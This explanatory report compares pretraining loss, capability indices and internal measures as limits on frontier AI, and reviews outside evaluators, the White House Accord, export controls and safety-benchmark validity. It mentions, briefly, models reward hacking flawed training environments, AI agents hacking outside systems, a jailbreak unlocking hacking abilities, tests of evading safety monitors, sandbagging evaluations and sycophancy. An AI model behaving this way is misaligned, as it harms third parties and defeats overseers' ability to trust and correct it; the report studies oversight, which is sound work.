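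The sharp bend in the data could also be partly due to a flaw in the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), by Mowshowitz, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI admits that its test set is small. It also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the new method splits the same code into fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises. That would hide some of the progress before 2026 and make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

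### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models and also falls over time. He calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

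The most serious is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI publishes its own scores for the same models, with a range of uncertainty:

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index (range) |
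|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 (118–131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (144–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131–139) |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 is clearly more capable on both indices. Similarly, Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A cap on capability needs an upper bound. According to Faisal, however, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities "but not an upper bound".

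OpenAI's longer record supports him. Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, while Epoch AI's score for OpenAI's models rose from 126 to 152. A company that tracked only its models' loss would have missed most of that improvement.

Kaplan also objects that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists changes to the training setup and the test format among the methods. Another way is to make the model less confident, because loss depends on a model's confidence as well as on whether it is right. Suppose two models each make ten choices between two possible tokens. The first gives the right token a probability of 60% every time, so its top choice is always right, but its loss is 0.51. The second gives the right token 95% nine times and 20% once,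 so it gets one choice wrong, but its loss is only 0.21.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) likewise finds that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Because loss depends on confidence, a company near a limit could raise its model's loss by making the model less confident in every prediction. The model's first choices would not change as long as the order of the choices stayed the same. An inspector with full access could probably reverse this. It would be harder to detect a company that left the kind of code used in the test out of pretraining and taught it to the model afterwards.

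Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but a limit on loss would reverse that incentive. A company whose training data accidentally included the test would only hurt itself, because its model would seem closer to the limit than it was.

Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining would push companies to pretrain smaller models and use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in environments where software marks its work. If the marking is flawed, the model can learn to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

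Companies would almost certainly respond to such a limit in this way, much as Caputo feared when he warned governments against rules that depend on pretraining. It is less certain that the result would be more dangerous. Recent frontier models have had large amounts of both kinds of training, so it is hard to know how safe a model with the same abilities would be if it had learned more of them in pretraining.

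Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit on loss alone. Pachocki proposed something slightly broader, "perplexity and other measurements", but did not name the other measurements. Kaplan suggests three: a score for the finished model's overall ability, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Why the two companies' figures cannot be compared

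OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, and some code is much easier to predict than other code. A file of standard settings might give a loss of 0.3, while unusual research software might give 1.5. A lower loss at one company could mean that it has a better model or only that its programmers write more repetitive code.

The companies also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose both companies test their models on the same 1,000 characters of code:

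| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss over the passage | 225 | 225 |
| Number of tokens | 250 | 300 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Loss per character | 0.225 | 0.225 |

The two models predict the passage equally well, but company B seems to have passed the point where OpenAI's models began making mathematical discoveries. A common limit per token would have stopped company B and let company A continue. Anthropic would be in company B's position, so it has both a technical and a commercial reason to resist such a limit.

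O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, treats the effect of tokens as a serious obstacle. It is fairly easy to remove by dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes. Only a shared test can remove the effect of using different code. Such a test would need:

- passages that no company has trained on, which means new and secret text that the tester replaces regularly
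- enough text to give a precise result, including ordinary prose and science as well as code
- mostly human writing, because a model may be unusually good at predicting text that a related model wrote
- fixed rules on the format and on how much of the preceding text the model can read, since more context makes prediction easier
- a definition of when pretraining ends, so that a company cannot move part of it into a later stage
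- a trusted tester who can confirm that the company has submitted the model it really uses.

Much of this is possible, because NIST's AITE platform already runs companies' models on secret data. But the companies would have to let the tester use their base models, which are among their most valuable secrets. The tester might have to work on each company's own computers.

Until such a test exists, each company could at least compare its new models with its old ones. Mowshowitz argues that this comparison matters most at first. The companies should still state the change as a percentage, because if both models in the table improved by 10%, company A's loss per token would fall by 0.09 and company B's by 0.075.

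### Capability indices

Kaplan would add a score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures the finished model. Like the GLMM that Keller and colleagues recommend, the index estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together, so it can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. An increase from 150 to 160 therefore need not add as much risk as one from 160 to 170.

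The index responds to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's loss barely changed that year. In 2026, loss fell much faster, but neither this index nor METR's own, the MCI, departed from its trend.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR suggested a reason for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, while many benchmarks let a model reason at length before it answers, so a better base model may not improve the benchmark score by as much. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than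 its usual reports. Because of the gap, a limit on loss and a limit on the index could take effect at very different times.

An index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four metrics and found none in the one based on WeirdML V2. This benchmark is a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model has only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers may not have trained their models much for those conditions. Someone who wanted to show that AI was not accelerating could choose more benchmarks like this.

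The uncertainty is large enough to matter for a rule. GPT-5.2 scored 152, with a range from 149 to 157. If companies had agreed to stop at 155, nobody could have been sure whether the model had reached that limit, just as the imaginary regulator could not be sure about a chatbot with six unsafe answers. The problem may get worse, because METR is finding capabilities harder to measure as they improve, according to its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

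Companies have some reason not to hide the ability of the models they sell, because customers want high scores. That reason does not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own research. The company could meet a limit by not trying very hard to get good answers from the model when testing it.

Another weakness of an index is that a company can calculate it only once it has a model that can do the tests. By then, it has already spent the money on training, and thieves could steal the model. By contrast, a company can measure loss during pretraining and stop the run.

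### Measuring what happens inside a company

Anthropic had proposed a different approach in September, when it published figures on its own operations. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators inside the company check the figures.

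AI's share of the research is directly relevant to the fear that AI will soon improve itself without human supervision, but a large share does not necessarily mean fast progress. If researchers spend 40% of their time writing code and AI makes that part ten times faster, the same work takes 64% as long. The researchers are then only about 1.6 times as fast, even if AI writes nearly all the code.

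The real gain could be larger or smaller. In a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one participant objected that the share of work done by AI ignores how AI changes the work a company chooses to do. The measure would understate progress if a team used AI to run experiments that were impractical before. A team might also produce a lot of code of little value because AI makes it so easy to write, and the measure would then be too high.

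Kaplan suggests measuring how much AI speeds up research, which addresses the question more directly but is harder to estimate. According to Globaia, even after examining Anthropic from the inside, METR would not have been surprised if the company's pace of progress had risen by a factor of only 1.3, or by as much as 3.

Oversight of agents is the measure most closely related to Pachocki's milestone. Anthropic defines it as its ability to oversee agents on its own systems and intervene in what they do. A company that measures only how much its monitors read can overestimate its oversight. If agents take a million actions and ten are harmful, a monitor might read them all but recognise only five of the harmful ones. Its coverage would be 100%, even though it missed half of the harmful actions. Kaplan's proposal to test whether a model can evade monitors is better because it measures what the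 monitors miss.

How a company divides its computing power is less directly tied to any particular harm, but a regulator could check it against the company's chips and records. The figures should also show whether companies that agreed to limit pretraining had moved their chips to reinforcement learning, which is one of Kaplan's worries.

### Choosing between the measures

| Measure | Can people compare companies? | Can outsiders verify it? | Is it hard to game? | Is it close to the risk? |
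|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Only with a shared test | Yes, with access to the base model | No, a company can make it look worse | Only partly, because it leaves out later training |
| Capability index | Yes, if they take the same tests | Yes for public models | Partly | Closer, but it mixes harmless and dangerous abilities |
| AI's share of research | Not without common definitions | Only from inside | No, because it depends on what counts as work | Close, but a poor guide to speed |
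| Oversight of agents | Not without common tests | Only from inside | Better if testers try to evade the monitors | Very close |
| Division of compute | Fairly well | Yes, from records and chips | Partly, since one run can serve several purposes | Distant |

Loss would be useful as an early signal. If a company's new base model had a much lower loss than its last one, the company would pause before reinforcement learning and test what the model could do. The company would not need to compare its models with other companies' models, and it would be using loss for what Kaplan agrees it does well. A small fall in loss would be a poor reason to skip testing, so the company should also test the model again whenever reinforcement learning has made it much more capable.

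The decision to continue should then depend mainly on whether the monitors work against that model. Under what Altman calls the White House Accords, labs agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety, and he hopes a discussion of perplexity will help. They could begin by supplying the missing half of Pachocki's rule, a shared test of monitors that has a pass mark and that outsiders can run. If they agreed only on a loss, such as 0.70, a company that reached it would still not know what it had to do before continuing.

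## Who checks the numbers

If AI companies agreed on a shared test of their monitors, someone outside them would have to run it. Outsiders also need to check the measures already in use, because the public knows most refusal rates, benchmark scores and losses only from the developers.

Suppose the developer of the poison gas chatbot tells the regulator that it found six unsafe answers to 200 requests. An overseer who wants to know whether that number means anything needs five things:

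1. Access to the model and its records. The overseer has to read the answers, and also see the records of every test, because a developer that ran the test three times could report only the best result.
2. Competence. Someone has to know enough chemistry to tell whether the other 194 answers are really harmless.
3. Independence. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to accept a doubtful answer.
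4. Freedom to publish. Suppose ten evaluators each test a chatbot with a true unsafe rate of 6%, and the developer can block any report. By luck, about two of them will find a rate below 5%. If the developer lets only those reports appear, the public will see two honest tests that agree with each other and are both wrong.
5. Power to act on a bad result. The evaluator can do without this power if it reports to someone who has it.

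None of the main arrangements clearly meets all five conditions:

| Who checks | Access | Competence | Independence from the developer | Freedom to publish | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Full | High | None | Full | Can delay its own release |
| CAISI (US) | By agreement | High | Yes | In doubt | Through the Commerce Department |
| AISI (UK) | By agreement | High | Yes | Publishes critical results | None |
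| EU AI Office | Can demand it | Few staff, but can appoint experts | Yes | Must protect trade secrets | Fines, restrictions and recalls |
| Auditor under the White House Accord | Not specified | Not specified | Promised | Not specified | Reports to the board |
| METR at Anthropic | Wide, by consent | High | Unpaid, but needs the company's consent | Yes, apart from redactions | None |

### Developers' reports on themselves

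A developer knows its models better than anyone, but readers of its reports can rarely tell how good the evidence is. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that research automation by Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model.

METR (2026) reviewed that argument with the help of unpublished material. It agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, had since indicated that the model could not do research in key areas. Readers without that evidence had to either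 trust Anthropic or reject a conclusion that was probably true.

Self-reporting also depends on developers noticing and disclosing their own accidents. After the summer's break-ins by AI agents that were being tested, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, called the companies' voluntary reports insufficient. Arnold wants companies to be legally required to report incidents and the government to be able to investigate the serious ones. California's SB 53 already includes a narrow version of this reporting requirement.

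### Testing by agreement

CAISI and AISI test models that developers agree to give them. Independent testing can add evidence that a developer's own tests do not provide. AISI's exercises with Astra, for example, suggested the opposite of OpenAI's own behaviour tests. But AISI is not a regulator, so OpenAI could release the model whatever AISI found.

AISI could also lose its access for reasons unrelated to the developers. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks whether the unpublished American testing framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI may no longer see most of the world's strongest models before release.

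CAISI is closer to the officials who can restrict a model. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the government assesses the risks of frontier models itself. When a member asked who did the analysis, he named CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). A bad result at CAISI could therefore lead to an order to take a model off the market.

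However, CAISI is in the same department as the officials who would issue the order, and Senator Budd's office has cited reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its findings. If CAISI judged a model safe and the Commerce Secretary restricted it anyway, the public might never learn what CAISI had found.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office can evaluate a model without the provider's consent. Since August 2026, the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to enforce its right under the AI Act to demand a provider's documents. If the documents do not show whether the provider is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or ask for the source code.

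If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses access can be fined, and it can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a provider, restricted a model or announced a compulsory evaluation under these powers. Four months is a short time for a procedure that usually starts with documents and discussions, so it is too early to conclude that the office is reluctant to use them. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

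Finding people with the necessary skills may be the harder problem. The office has few staff and gets technical help from outsiders, including METR. METR also works with AISI and has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Few organisations have these skills, so regulators may have to rely on experts who also need the companies' goodwill.

### The White House Accord

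On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
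2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Banks organise their risk controls in a similar way, but they also have a regulator that can punish them. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later, and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

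Basu also mentions a *New York Times* report from the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, a second internal team would have helped only if the executives had listened to it. The board committee could make more of a difference because the people who run the controls report directly to it.

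The outside auditor could be valuable too, but the four layers don't specify who chooses the auditor, what it may see or whether anyone publishes its findings. An auditor that checks only the controls also doesn't have to judge whether their targets are safe enough. Suppose a company wants its monitor to catch 85% of harmful actions, and the monitor catches 90% in a test. The auditor can confirm that the monitor meets its target without assessing whether the company can safely miss one harmful action in ten. Power found the same weakness in audits of hospitals and schools.

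### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far was at Anthropic, where METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at double the normal pace of progress, and outsiders have little of the data needed to tell whether the company has reached it.

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and the work took roughly half a person-year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. However, Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

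The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. It also learned when a model had become available to most Anthropic staff. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) considers this date one of the most useful in the assessment, because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it gave more access than METR had expected.

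METR's estimates of the acceleration depended heavily on the method:

| Method | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times |

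METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The 95% interval for the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run, and the experiment may fail.

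METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies that without AI it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

### What the redactions removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

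The public can therefore follow the analysis of the capability index, but can see little of the evidence that shaped the team's overall judgement. A reader who prefers the estimate of 1.4 might conclude that Anthropic is well short of its threshold, while one who prefers 1.9 might conclude that it is almost there. The redacted evidence might show which reader is right. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

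Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The public knows that METR found no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further, but not what METR examined to reach that conclusion. For outsiders, "about twice as fast" is closer to a judgement, like OpenAI's that Astra was "Critical", than to a measurement.

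The public still learned something from the assessment that Anthropic had not disclosed. In August the company had written in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

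The public sentence fairly summarized Anthropic's best guess but did not show how close that guess was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. That is a real safety concern, but the details are also worth a lot of money, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the redaction protects the public and how much protects the company. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, cited both safety and commercial reasons and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report, which would show the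 evidence to people who can act on it and do not sell AI models.

### Embedded evaluators

METR has worked with Anthropic on very different terms in the same year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had the weakest arrangement, relying only on the company's internal report. Before Mythos 5.1 came out, METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic.

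| METR's work | What METR had | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September | Ten working days with the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | The internal risk report | Redact any part or veto publication |
| Assessment of AI research, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information |

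Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, and METR did not change its conclusions. But Anthropic could have vetoed the review, so readers cannot know whether it vetoed others.

In October 2026 Anthropic began embedding outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises them access similar to that of employees, starting with a team from METR. Six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require some redactions. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

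Embedding evaluators in a company should help most with access. An evaluator who works in the building can find out which tests the company ran but did not report, and can ask the researchers what a strange result means. Embedding could also weaken evaluators' independence. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company, but people who work alongside its staff for months may come to see its problems as the staff do. The company can also end a voluntary arrangement if it dislikes the results.

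*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five elements that Amodei wants in any effective AI law, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing. A legal requirement would stop a company from dismissing its evaluators. The law should also specify who settles disputes about redactions, because otherwise the company would still control what the public sees.

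In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that outside investigators should aim to publish evidence as well as verdicts. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. She thinks most companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, so investigators should first produce more evidence. If they publish it, competitors can copy the methods that work, scientists outside the industry can join the debate, and everyone can judge whether the investigators do good work.

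Cotra's example is METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published its methods, but not its prompts or code. The Anthropic assessment fell well short of that standard, although METR had unusually good access. A company is probably more willing to open its records if it can redact the report, so a law that limited redactions without also requiring access might leave the public with less evidence.

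### How the government withdrew two models

None of this gives METR any power over Anthropic, but in June 2026 the US government showed that it could restrict who used the company's models. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order that set up voluntary testing, Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that certain exports need a licence. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, even an Anthropic employee in the United States, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

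The government did not publish its reasons. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports that an American company had warned senior officials about a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. The jailbreak reportedly gave people access to the models' full hacking abilities. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and also found in other models.

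On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026) writes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got the model back. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to make sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

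The legal basis was unusual. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Since 2009 the department had advised companies that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if no software or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to cancel the order.

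### Whether voluntary testing became licensing

The executive order makes testing voluntary and states that it creates no licensing requirement. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that developers may ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. An early commentary on Mondaq predicted that companies might feel obliged to take part anyway, to avoid national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations.

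The withdrawal made that prediction more convincing. Then OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thought this answered the question of whether the government had singled out Anthropic. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) described GPT-5.6 as waiting for government approval. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, likewise argues that the government's steps together create a licensing regime, though no single step does.

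Kessler's testimony in July supports them. A congressman asked whether the government could make the next company come forward, and Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's procedure. According to S&P Global, he also said the letter to Anthropic had not needed the review by other departments that a licence application gets.

"Licensing in practice" is a fair description for now, because a large American developer has to assume that an unapproved release could end like Anthropic's. There are two good arguments against the description. The first is that no law makes a developer wait for permission, and OpenAI called its limited release a short-term step. The second is that the threat depends on a doubtful reading of export law. If a court ruled that remote access is not an export, the government would lose much of its power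 over a company that refused to take part.

A normal licensing system, however, would publish its criteria, set a deadline for decisions and let companies appeal. Two articles on the website Just Security had criticised the June order a few days before the withdrawal. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order contained the basis of a workable system but should have been mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. The withdrawal introduced the compulsion that Olaizola Rosenblat had found missing, but did so through the kind of executive discretion that Heath had criticised.

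The Commerce Department's arrangement does give the government more power. It is the only one in the first table that has taken a leading model away from customers against its developer's wishes. If a model could help people break into hospitals or power stations, a government that had to wait for a new law would act too late. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

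Without published criteria, though, other developers cannot tell from the episode how serious a jailbreak has to be to halt sales of a model, or what Anthropic did to get its models back. If disclosing a jailbreak could cost a company weeks of sales, it might also search less thoroughly for jailbreaks or keep quiet about those it finds.

Outsiders cannot rule out that the government had other motives either. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Some observers suspected that the government was targeting the company. They may have been wrong, but the government published no evidence that would settle the matter.

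Commerce could publish criteria without revealing any software flaws. Mayer Brown suggests that it use an existing category of export controls to list the technical features that concern it, so that every developer can see them. A rank on the planned scale of jailbreak severity could be one of those features. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain a known flaw might rank low, and one that gets it to write a working attack on an unknown flaw might rank high. If Commerce announced which rank justified a withdrawal, developers could test for it before release, and outside evaluators could check whether the government had followed its own rule.

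## Why a good score may not mean a safe model

Suppose an independent auditor with full access sends the poison gas chatbot 200 dangerous requests and finds no unsafe answers. The developer has hidden nothing and the auditor has made no mistakes. The chatbot could still be dangerous, for any of four reasons:

- The test may measure something other than safety, such as whether the chatbot recognises the word "poison".
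- People may use the chatbot in ways that the test did not imitate.
- Unsafe answers may be too rare to turn up in 200 attempts.
- The developer may have adjusted the chatbot until it passed tests like this one, without making it safer elsewhere.

Fixing one of these problems may do nothing to solve the others. For example, sending a model three million requests instead of 200 would reveal rarer failures, but it wouldn't help if the test measured the wrong thing.

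### The test measures something else

A test has construct validity if it measures the concept its makers say it measures. Two surveys from 2026 suggest that the case for construct validity is weak for many safety benchmarks.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks. They recorded by hand which risks each one covers, how it turns results into numbers, and what connects those numbers to harm in the world:

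| Feature | Share of the 210 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Covers only known risks, with triggers chosen in advance | 81% |
| Relies mainly on a pass/fail rate | 79% |
| Uses single, isolated exchanges with the model | 68% |
| Takes its definitions or measures from an established framework, regulation or social standard | 38% |
| Distinguishes between more and less severe harm | 17% |

The paper presents its exact counts as indicative, since sorting benchmarks by hand takes judgement, but the gaps are large enough to matter. A test that grades one answer to one question misses a user who collects a dangerous recipe in ten harmless-looking pieces. And when benchmark designers use no outside framework, they decide for themselves what counts as unsafe.

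The other survey, *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), catalogued 195 benchmarks and found that they often use the same name for different measurements. A "safety score" can mean that a model never leaks forbidden information, that it gives safe advice to a particular person, or that it meets a weighted set of medical criteria. Of the 195 benchmarks, 165 are only in English, and 137 have code repositories that Solanke classes as stale, so mistakes in those 137 may go uncorrected.

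The choice of grader can matter more than the choice of questions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five benchmarks that all draw on AI companies' usage policies, and graded the answers to each one's questions with the graders from all five. They tested 13 open models, three of which people had altered to remove their refusals. These are the results for one set of questions, where every grader saw the same answers:

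| Grader taken from | What it looks for | Answers it marks unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Almost any answer at all | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | About 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A serious breach of policy | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

The graders mostly agreed about which models were safest and least safe, but not about those in between. One model, which its developer had adapted for finance, moved nine places in the ranking of 13 models depending on which questions and grader were used. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate, where context matters more in deciding whether an answer is harmful.

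### Safetywashing

A safety benchmark can also be a test of general ability under another name. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for this by ranking 26 chat models on general ability, using 12 ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and common sense. They then compared that ranking with the models' rankings on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other:

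| Safety benchmark | What a model must do | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, with clear context | Answer questions about people from the facts given | 0.77 |
| BBQ, with ambiguous context | Avoid filling gaps with stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoid harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
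| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

For comparison, the ordinary ability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a higher ETHICS score, and announce progress on safety without having done any safety work. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". The safety benchmarks that correlate highly with ability mostly test what a model knows. Several of those with low or negative correlations test how it tends to behave, including sycophancy, on which the more capable models did worse.

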